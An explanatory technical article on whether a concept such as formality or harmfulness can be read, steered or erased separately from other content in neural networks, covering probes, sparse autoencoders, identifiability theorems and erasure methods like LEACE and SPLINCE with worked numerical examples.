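# Can a concept be separated from the content it is entangled with in a neural network?

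## What separating a concept from its content would mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to continue text this way, and nobody writes rules about politeness or chemistry into them. An engineer who wants a trained model to write less stiffly, or to stop helping with poisons, therefore has no line of code to edit. Researchers instead try to find a single concept inside the network and adjust or delete it without changing anything else. A "concept" here is any property that someone wants to read, change or remove, such as formality, harmfulness, a value like honesty, or a field of knowledge. "Content" is everything else in the text or image that should stay the same.

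In a formal letter of complaint from a tenant whose boiler is broken, formality is the concept and the message about the boiler is the content. Most people could rewrite the letter casually and keep the grievance, so style and message seem fairly easy to separate. In a request about a dangerous chemical, harmfulness is the concept and chemistry is the content. These are harder to separate because the facts that would help a poisoner also help someone who wants to know which cleaning products not to mix.

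Separation is harder when developers try to remove a value or a capability from a model. For example, they may want to delete the ability to help with chemical weapons but keep the ability to teach chemistry. If the two abilities are entangled, meaning that they share structure inside the network, developers must either leave some of the dangerous ability in place or lose some of the content they meant to keep, which is called collateral damage.

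### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, the few thousand numbers in an activation specify a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that how far an activation lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea draws heavily on early word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

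The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction holds unevenly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of word analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Some concepts have other shapes, such as the days of the week, which several language models represent on a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset.

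Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and the direction for formality is (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. The letter of complaint produces the activation (5, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2. This is the projection of the activation onto the direction, and it serves as the letter's formality score. A casual note with the same grievance produces (2, 0) and scores 1.2.

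A probe is a small classifier that learns to make such readings. Researchers feed it activations from texts they have labelled formal or informal, and a linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation. Steering does the reverse, using the concept to change the text. Adding five times the formality direction to the casual note's activation turns (2, 0) into (5, 4), and the later layers then compute what they would have computed for the formal letter. To get a steering direction, researchers commonly subtract the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

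Both tools start from a concept that someone has already named, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without named concepts. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with as few active features as possible. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers turned towards the bridge. The names need some caution because quite different dictionaries can meet the training objective about equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data and the stated assumptions determine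 the underlying factors, up to harmless relabelling and rescaling.

### Reading, changing and removing are separate claims

The claim that a model has a direction for formality can mean that one can read formality separately from other content, that one can change it separately, or that one can remove it separately. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Reading a concept alone requires a probe that tracks the concept regardless of content. A formality probe trained only on formal complaints and casual invitations may have learned to detect complaints, so the test must include casual complaints and formal invitations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a strict version of this test, requiring each probe to score well on its own concept and no better than chance on every other. A probe can also fail because the network organises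 the information by a different concept from the one the researchers first had in mind. When Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

Reading a concept accurately from a network's activations shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes could read "audience expertise" from a model's activations, but pushing the activations along that direction did not steer what the model wrote. Pushing along other probe directions had the predicted effects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that readable information may have no causal connection to a model's output. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable*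 (2026) describes vectors that steer a model into performing a task even though the logit lens, which passes activations through the model's own output layer, cannot decode the task from them. This is weaker evidence that the information is unreadable than a failed probe would be, because the logit lens is not trained and can only produce words from the model's vocabulary.

Showing that a concept can be changed alone requires changing it and measuring what else changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on two criteria: completeness, how fully it changes the target, and selectivity, how far it leaves other properties untouched. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value on either lowers it sharply. This matters because an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective. For the letter, the test would be whether steering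 makes the prose casual while keeping the boiler, the three weeks and the demand for money. In Joshi and colleagues' example about refusal, even a successful intervention shows only that editing certain activations changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will hold against a new way of tricking the model.

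Removal is stricter still, because nothing of the concept may remain recoverable. It takes two forms, concept erasure and unlearning. Concept erasure edits activations until a stated class of classifiers can no longer detect the concept in them. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) adds that erasure should preserve the rest of the information, and notes that concepts correlated with the target are at risk of being damaged. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Developers usually specify the task with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same.

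Removing a concept from the reach of a stated class of classifiers may leave it readable by others. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a network that stores two features in a single number: plus one if only the first is present, minus one if only the second is, and zero if neither or both are. When the features are rare, a rule based on the number's sign recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout never accounts for more than half of the variation in either. An eraser that defeats linear probes may therefore leave the concept readable by a simple nonlinear classifier, and also by the network's own later layers, which are nonlinear. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts a result of Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from the activations at one layer and found that newly trained probes could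 often recover it at later layers. A removal test therefore has to include the layers after the edit.

A test for separation also has to examine the model's hidden activations, not just its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a secret can reduce the information about it in the output to nearly zero. The amount in the hidden activations doesn't change, because it depends only on the backbone. A model that declines to discuss the dangerous chemical may therefore have had only its answers suppressed. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for developers who have to comply with legislation.

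### Four sources of entanglement

**Co-occurrence in the data.** If every formal text in a collection is a complaint and every casual one an invitation, nobody can tell from that collection whether a method has found formality or the difference between complaints and invitations. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together, the recovered quantity reflects neither one separately. Weaker correlations also cause problems. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that accompany the concept. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough in principle to separate them, though somebody has to know which examples to look for. Without labels or further assumptions, mathematical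 results show that recovering the true factors cannot be guaranteed.

**Overlapping directions.** The earlier two-number example can also include a direction for complaint, (1, 0). The letter's activation (5, 4) is then five units of formality, (3, 4), plus two units of complaint, (2, 0). Projection onto the formality direction gave 6.2 instead of 5 because the two directions are not perpendicular, so the complaint adds 1.2. Shi and colleagues call this cross-talk. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) avoids it, giving exactly 5 for the formal letter and 0 for the casual note.

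That perfect probe would be a poor guide to steering. Moving the casual note in the probe's direction, from (2, 0) to (2, 4), raises formality to five units but lowers complaint from two units to minus one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Doubling the scale of one axis doubles the steering vector's entry on that axis but halves the probe's weight. Yao and colleagues find a related conflation in a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. One experiment in that study added a vector to activations at its full length, while another deleted everything along the vector's direction, an edit that doesn't depend on length. Both edits worked, and the study reported them as evidence for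 a single refusal direction.

The toy case has an exact linear probe for each concept because it has two concepts and two dimensions. Networks appear to store many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Experiments on small networks with known features show that it can arise in training. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in a plane, so an edit to one disturbs others. Shi and colleagues set three directions at 120 degrees to one another. A simple non-linear rule recovers a feature exactly if it is the only one active, but three equally active features cancel to zero, and no probe, linear or not, can distinguish that case from an empty input. Superposition is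 workable because most features are absent from most texts. For the same reason, an edit can look clean on inputs with few active features and go wrong on inputs with many.

Two directions may be perpendicular at the layer where a researcher edits them and still feed the same computation in a later layer. In the chemical example, a later layer might combine harmfulness with topic to determine whether the model refuses, how much detail it gives and what tone it takes. Turning harmfulness down would then change all three. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect with sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features tracked only one concept, but steering the best feature for a concept often changed several other concepts by the final layer. Some of these changes may come from overlap at the steered layer, so the experiment does not isolate later computation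 as the cause. It does show that steering a feature can affect other concepts at the final layer even if the feature tracks only one concept where it is steered.

**Overlap by definition.** Some concepts include part of their content by definition, so the two can be inseparable even if the network has no flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates what a sentence says from its force, meaning what the speaker does by uttering it. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The force varies here while the words stay fixed, which favours separation. But some kinds of force restrict the content. People can promise only what lies ahead and within their control, and can apologise only for what has already happened. A threat likewise needs something unwelcome to threaten, and a complaint needs a grievance. An editor can make the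 tenant's letter casual and keep the boiler, but would struggle to remove the complaint while keeping every word about the boiler.

Values raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses words such as "cruel" and "selfish", which both judge and describe an act. A bad act, for example, counts as selfish only if the agent puts themselves ahead of others. Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement and the description are distinct parts. John McDowell argued that if they were, an outsider who did not grasp a community's values could learn from the description alone which acts its moral words cover, which he thought impossible. Defenders of separation reply that "selfish" might mean "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The parts would then be distinct, even though the description alone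 would not determine which acts are selfish.

On either account, some of the description belongs to the concept, and harmfulness seems to work similarly. A request about a chemical is harmful because of what the substance does to a body, how much of it the person wants and what they intend to do with it. If a direction separated harmful chemistry requests from harmless ones but carried no information about these factors, it would probably be tracking something else, such as a hostile tone.

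## When the factors behind data can be told apart

Disentanglement research tried to build separation into a network from the start. The field worked mostly with images and assumed that a few factors generate each one. For a picture of a toy car, these might be the model of car, its angle and the lighting. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own coordinate, so that turning the car changes only one number. Researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled data, and expected them to be easier to interpret and to let later systems learn from fewer examples.

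The usual tool was the variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of slightly noisy numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution in which they are statistically independent. Many variants strengthened this push, on the theory that independent numbers would correspond to the true factors.

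### Rotated factors produce the same data

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. Suppose that two independent factors, formality (F) and anger (A), generate a collection of letters, and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

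U = (F − A)/√2 and V = (F + A)/√2

Each new factor has mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of F and A, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian factors with zero covariance are independent, so U and V are independent standard Gaussians, like F and A. Plotted as points, the letters form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

The letters do not change either. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same letters from U and V that the original decoder produces from F and A. But if a letter becomes two units more formal and no angrier, U and V both rise by 1.41. Someone who sees only the letters, however many, cannot tell whether they came from formality and anger or from the two mixtures.

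Real factors rarely follow bell curves, and factors with other distributions seem possible to tell apart. Two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square gives a diamond, in which knowing one coordinate narrows the range of the other, so the coordinates are no longer independent. When data are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian factors, a method called independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the factors, except for their order and scale.

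The clue disappears if the decoder can be nonlinear. In their proof, Locatello and colleagues convert each factor's value to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value on a bell curve. They then rotate the resulting Gaussian factors and reverse the conversions. For example, two uniform factors with the values 0.84 and 0.5 have bell-curve values of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.5 again. Raising only the first original factor from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore raises both new factors from 0.5 to 0.76, even though the new factors are also independent and uniform.

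The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations of these factors leave that distribution unchanged and make every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a related conclusion in 1999. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a method will separate the factors, but a method can still succeed if its inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, happen to match the way the data arose.

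### Twelve thousand models

To see whether the methods of the time had such preferences, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods at six strengths each, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came down to the random seed, which often made a run with poor settings score higher than one with good settings.

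Without labels, a user also couldn't reliably pick out the lucky runs. Settings that had scored best in one run matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the researchers reused them on the same dataset with the same score. That fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was chosen at random too. As the push for independence grew stronger, the noisy numbers used in training became less correlated, but the noise-free averages that researchers took as the representation generally became more correlated.

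Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help later classifiers learn from fewer examples. This is only weak evidence that disentanglement doesn't help, since most of the models had failed to achieve it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, expanded it to over 14,000 models and eight datasets. It also found systematic disagreements between the scores about which models were disentangled.

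### What restores identifiability

The most direct way to tell the factors apart is to use labels. If someone labels each letter's formality, the labels match F but not U or V. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what weaker forms of supervision can guarantee. These include labels for only some factors, pairs of examples that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

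Pairs can also help when nobody labels the factors. If two versions of a letter differ only in formality, one number changes in the original coordinates and two change in the rotated ones. If other pairs differ only in anger, choosing the coordinates in which the fewest numbers change will recover F and A. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) developed this approach for pairs of images that share some factors, generally without assuming that anyone knows which ones or how many. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes the requirement more strictly, as knowing how many factors changed in each pair but not which ones.

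Data from several environments can also expose a rotation. Suppose that formality has a variance of 1 in letters to friends but 4 in letters to landlords, while anger has a variance of 1 in both. The covariance of U and V is then zero among the letters to friends and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 among the letters to landlords. Only rotations that merely swap the original factors or flip their signs produce factors that are independent in both environments. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reviews more general theorems of this kind, in which the factors are independent given the environment or time of each example. Such theorems typically need every factor to have some chance of changing.

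To intervene is to set a factor from outside instead of waiting for it to vary. This helps when factors depend on each other, as formality and anger probably do in real letters. Joshi and colleagues note in their 2026 position paper on causality that recovering causal variables typically requires observations under several interventions.

Assumptions about how factors turn into data can make it possible to tell the factors apart without supervision. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process generating the data nearly preserves distances. Sliding a white square across a black image meets the distance condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The percentile trick stretches some regions and squeezes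 others, so the condition limits how much it can distort the factors. If an autoencoder reconstructs such data perfectly and its decoder also nearly preserves distances, it recovers the factors approximately, up to a rotation that ICA can then undo.

Nelson and colleagues tested this recipe on four image datasets. On a measure of how far each coordinate encoded a single factor, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA averaged 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. On the one dataset of real photographs, however, it scored 0.44, and all three specialised methods scored higher, by margins from slight to clear. The researchers used the true factors to choose training settings, so a user without labels should not expect scores this high.

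They then applied ICA to a large model of cell microscopy images, where differences between batches of experiments can hide biological effects. ICA made a classifier better at detecting genetic changes in batches it was not trained on. For one gene, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though just rescaling the features had already raised it to 0.72.

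### Content as what two views share

von Kügelgen and colleagues used pairs to define content and style. Their setting is a common way of training image networks, in which software makes two altered views of each image, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours. Content is whatever always stays the same between the two views, and style is whatever may change. Content may influence style under this definition, so the two need not be independent.

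They proved that a network recovers the content if it gives both views the same representation and spreads its representations out as much as possible. Any coordinate that depended on style would sometimes differ between the views, so requiring the representations to match excludes style. Spreading them out makes the network encode all the content and prevents it from mapping every image to the same point.

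This result, called block-identifiability, means that the learned representation is an invertible function of the true content, so it holds all the information about content and no separate information about style. Factors within the content may still be mixed together. The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible process turns continuous factors into images, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that the representation has as many dimensions as the content. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

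Even a representation that meets this standard can reveal style to a probe. In simulations where style was independent of content, the learned representation predicted 7% of the variation in style. When style depended on content, the representation predicted 80% of the variation in style and still predicted 99% of the variation in content. If tenants with broken boilers nearly always write formally, a representation that perfectly records the grievance will also predict the letter's formality well.

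Under this definition, what counts as style also depends on which pairs someone chooses. If the pairs keep the tenant's complaint but change the wording from formal to casual, formality is style. If they keep the formal wording but replace the broken boiler with a leaking roof, the boiler is style and formality is content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that the choice of augmentation "implicitly determines the content-style partition". They urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging, where a network trained to ignore colour might discard something that matters for a diagnosis. Designers of systems that separate writing style from content face the same choice when they decide which texts to label as different styles.

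Networks do not always learn the split that people intended. von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. Distorting the colours or cropping the image does not change the kind of object, so the kind of object should count as content in both cases. But when the networks were trained with colour distortion alone, a classifier reading the learned representation scored only 0.42 at identifying the object. It scored 0.28 with large crops alone and 0.97 with both together. With a single kind of alteration, the networks appear to have relied on other features that the two views of each image shared.

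### Sparse shifts between pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of pairs to trained language models. The two texts in a pair can differ in several unknown concepts at once. For example, one text might describe a pretty, pink, matte round frame and the other an ugly, grey, metallic round frame, so that three concepts change while the shape and the object stay fixed. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's, which cancels whatever the texts share. An autoencoder then learns to rebuild each difference from as few learned shifts as possible.

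The identifiability proof depends on the following assumptions:

- The activation is a linear function of the concepts, so each concept has a fixed direction.
- No direction of a varying concept is a combination of the others, which means that there cannot be more varying concepts than dimensions.
- The shifts are diverse. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first without the second, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

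Without a limit on the number of active shifts, accurate reconstruction recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture, so each learned steering vector can change every concept. Joshi and colleagues proved that limiting the average number of active shifts to the true average number of changed concepts removes the mixture, leaving only the order and scale unknown. The limit works for the same reason that F and A could be separated from U and V. Under the diversity assumption, any mixing increases the average number of coordinates that change. Each pair may change several concepts, even all but one of those that vary, and the concepts may be correlated, as long as no two always change together.

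Joshi and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the concepts by averaging the correlation between each labelled concept and its best-matching learned coordinate. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, their method scored 0.90 on word pairs with correlated concepts, compared with 0.58 for a public SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe trained with labels. On a dataset about refusal, their method scored 0.62, about the same as the SAE's 0.61 and well below the probe's 0.90.

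In these experiments, Joshi and colleagues also departed from the theorem by penalising the total size of the shifts instead of counting them, and by using many more coordinates than the theorem allows. In a separate test, adding coordinates beyond the number of varying concepts substantially lowered the recovery score but made steering more accurate, so better identification does not always mean better steering.

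Mueller and colleagues tested the method on the four-concept dataset they also used to test steering. Its recovery score held steady as they made two of the concepts more correlated in the training data, while the scores of ordinary probes began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. The probes still scored higher until the correlation reached about 0.9, so labels were still useful when someone knew which concepts to look for.

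### Applying the theorems to a trained language model

Most of this theory, as Mueller and colleagues point out, concerns representations that a network learns from scratch, while interpretability researchers start from a trained network. von Kügelgen and colleagues' guarantee applies to networks that reach the optimum of a particular training objective on particular pairs. It does not cover a language model trained to predict the next token, which uses neither that objective nor those pairs. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows only that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee the recovery of concepts, which leaves open whether the language model's concepts are entangled.

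Some theorems cover language models, but they establish something weaker. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that separate training runs arrive at the same representation, from structural identifiability, which means that the representation matches the true factors. Roeder and colleagues had earlier established the statistical kind for the last hidden layer of models like GPT, where two runs with unlimited data and perfect training would differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can mix formality with anger, as the 45-degree rotation did.

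This ambiguity matters more for changing a concept than for reading it. A linear probe can undo a linear mixture, but steering along one mixed coordinate changes several concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest in their position paper that a classifier can work despite linear mixing, that steering may require identifying only the space shared by a group of related concepts, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying every coordinate.

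Real models do not meet the ideal conditions even for statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After the best linear transformation of one copy's representations onto the other's, the average error was still 13% of the representation's overall width. The best possible rotation aligned the copies better than matching up coordinates did, and ICA, which uses no labels, achieved about a quarter of that improvement. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can make very similar predictions and still have highly dissimilar representations, so a model's output is a poor guide to how it arranges concepts internally.

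The same problem affects steering vectors. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many directions at a single layer have equivalent effects on behaviour. There are many directions in which a small change to an activation barely affects the output, so adding any of them to a working steering vector gives another that works about as well. A steering vector that makes letters more formal is therefore not necessarily the model's own direction for formality.

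Researchers also have no list of a language model's true concepts to check the assumptions against. They can collect more varied pairs, but some concepts may not vary in the way a guarantee needs. The sparse-shift guarantee for steering formality assumes that a letter's formality could change while everything else in it stayed the same. This may not be possible for harmfulness. If part of a request's content belongs to its harmfulness by definition, no possible text could show the result of steering harmfulness alone.

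## What it costs to remove one of two overlapping concepts

Even if we knew every concept's direction, we would still have trouble deleting just one. In the earlier two-number example, complaint had direction A = (1, 0) and formality had direction B = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. Their cosine, which measures overlap on a scale from −1 to 1, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The simplest way to delete formality is orthogonal projection, which subtracts from each activation its projection onto B. This reduces B to zero, but it also turns A into (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. The tenant's letter, (5, 4), contained two units of complaint. The projection turns it into (1.28, −0.96), which has length 1.6, so the complaint has lost a fifth of its strength and points in a different direction.

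An oblique projection avoids this loss by moving each activation parallel to B until it reaches the line through A. An activation (x, y) becomes (x − 0.75y, 0). This leaves A unchanged, maps B to zero, and turns the letter into (2, 0), which is exactly its complaint component. However, the projection lengthens some other vectors. For example, (0.8, −0.6) has length one and is perpendicular to B, but it becomes (1.25, 0), so any other feature or noise in that direction grows by a quarter.

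No other linear map can avoid this stretching. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that if two directions of length one have cosine ρ, every linear map that keeps the first and deletes the second stretches some vector by at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

The vector A − ρB has length √(1 − ρ²). The map deletes the B part and keeps A, which has length one, so it stretches this vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a cosine of 0.6 the factor is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25, and at 0.99 it is about 7.1. At 1 or −1 the two directions lie on the same line, so no linear map can separate them. Samanta and colleagues went on to study this case in small trained networks.

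They also proved a version for imperfect edits. Suppose that a map stretches no vector by more than a factor K, moves A by at most δ and leaves at most ε of B. Then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

At a cosine of 0.99 and a maximum stretch of 2, the right-hand side is about 0.72, so a map that deletes B completely must move A by at least about 72% of its length. At a cosine of 0.6 with no stretching allowed, the minimum is 20%. Multiplying the oblique projection's output by 0.8 achieves this minimum, because it shortens A by a fifth without changing its direction.

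An oblique projection can delete one direction and leave many others unchanged, as long as the deleted direction is not a linear combination of the others. Superposition, in which a network has more features than dimensions, makes this condition hard to meet. If the other features span the whole space, any linear map that leaves them all unchanged also leaves formality unchanged.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

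Researchers usually have labelled activations rather than known directions, so they need a definition of removal they can check on data. The standard definition is linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict its labels with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss can be any convex function, such as logistic loss.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than guess a concept's value if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, no coordinate of the activations covaries with the labels. The proof uses the fact that replacing each activation with the average for its concept value never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If those averages are all equal, the classifier then receives the same input every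 time and can only guess.

An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeats. In the two-number example, the perfect probe for formality had weights (0, 1.25), so the first round sets every activation's second number to zero. Five units of formality, (3, 4), become (3, 0). Formal texts still have a higher first number on average, so the next classifier can use it to detect formality. The second round then sets the first number to zero, which also removes the information about complaint.

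Belrose and colleagues saw the same kind of damage when they removed parts of speech from BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers per activation. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat the most common guess. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions. It replaces an activation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- μ is the average activation, so x − μ is the activation's distance from the average.
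- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
- P is an orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept's labels. A concept with two values has only one such direction, which joins the averages of the two groups.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

LEACE finds the part of the activation that covaries with the labels and subtracts it. This guarantees linear guardedness on the data used to fit it, and changes the activations less, in average squared distance, than any other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with the same guarantee. Once fitted, it can be applied to new activations without labels.

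Whitening usually makes LEACE an oblique projection. Suppose only formality and complaint vary in the toy data, and they vary independently. Whitening makes their directions perpendicular, whatever the original cosine, so LEACE sets every text's formality to the average and leaves its complaint unchanged. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing a concept by steering, which removes the concept's direction from activations, is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

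Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### When the concept and the task go together

If formality and complaint are correlated, LEACE deletes a direction that mixes the two. Suppose that formal texts average five more units of formality than casual ones and also two more units of complaint. The group averages then differ by (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4), which is the direction LEACE deletes. The tenant's formal complaint at (5, 4) therefore ends up at the same point as a casual text with no complaint at (0, 0).

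He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this loss on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to keep the signs of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in an image model's activations but erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

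LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Before erasure, the classifier detected pneumothorax more easily in patients with a tube than in patients without one. Afterwards, the cases with a tube were harder to detect, much as the formal complaint is lost in the toy example. A small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a nonlinear form.

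LEACE also left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Attackers who knew the diagnosis scored 0.870 before erasure and 0.771 after. He and colleagues proved that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when a concept and a task are correlated. If the activations keep a linear signal for the task, they cannot hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis.

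The proof splits the average difference in activations between patients with and without a tube into two parts. One part is the difference among patients with the same diagnosis. The other arises because patients with a tube have pneumothorax more often. If the diagnosis can still be read from the activations, the second part is not zero, so an eraser can bring the total to zero only by leaving differences within a diagnosis that cancel it.

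He and colleagues therefore built a version of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis. The linear score for pneumothorax recovered to 0.865, while attackers who knew the diagnosis did about as well as before, at 0.767. However, anyone who reads pneumothorax from the activations can still guess that a tube is likely. This is acceptable if the purpose is only to share a diagnosis, but not if nobody should be able to infer the treatment. In a second test on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the new version clearly helped only where the two attributes were strongly correlated.

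Another approach is to protect the task explicitly. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced a method, now called SPLINCE, that removes all covariance between the activations and the concept while keeping the activations' covariance with the task labels exactly the same. This is possible as long as the direction to delete and the direction to protect are different. Among the maps that do both, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the activations least.

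The method was tested on the last layer of three Llama language models, using sentences about people's jobs. It was meant to remove gender stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, but keep factual gender, such as the difference between a waiter and a waitress. The effect of each was measured by how much a one-unit rise in its score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

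| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect in Llama 3, but in Llama 2 it pushed the effect well above its original level. A method can therefore preserve a covariance exactly and still change how the model uses it. Holstege and colleagues warn that SPLINCE can distort activations, because it prioritizes preserving the protected covariance over keeping the change small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

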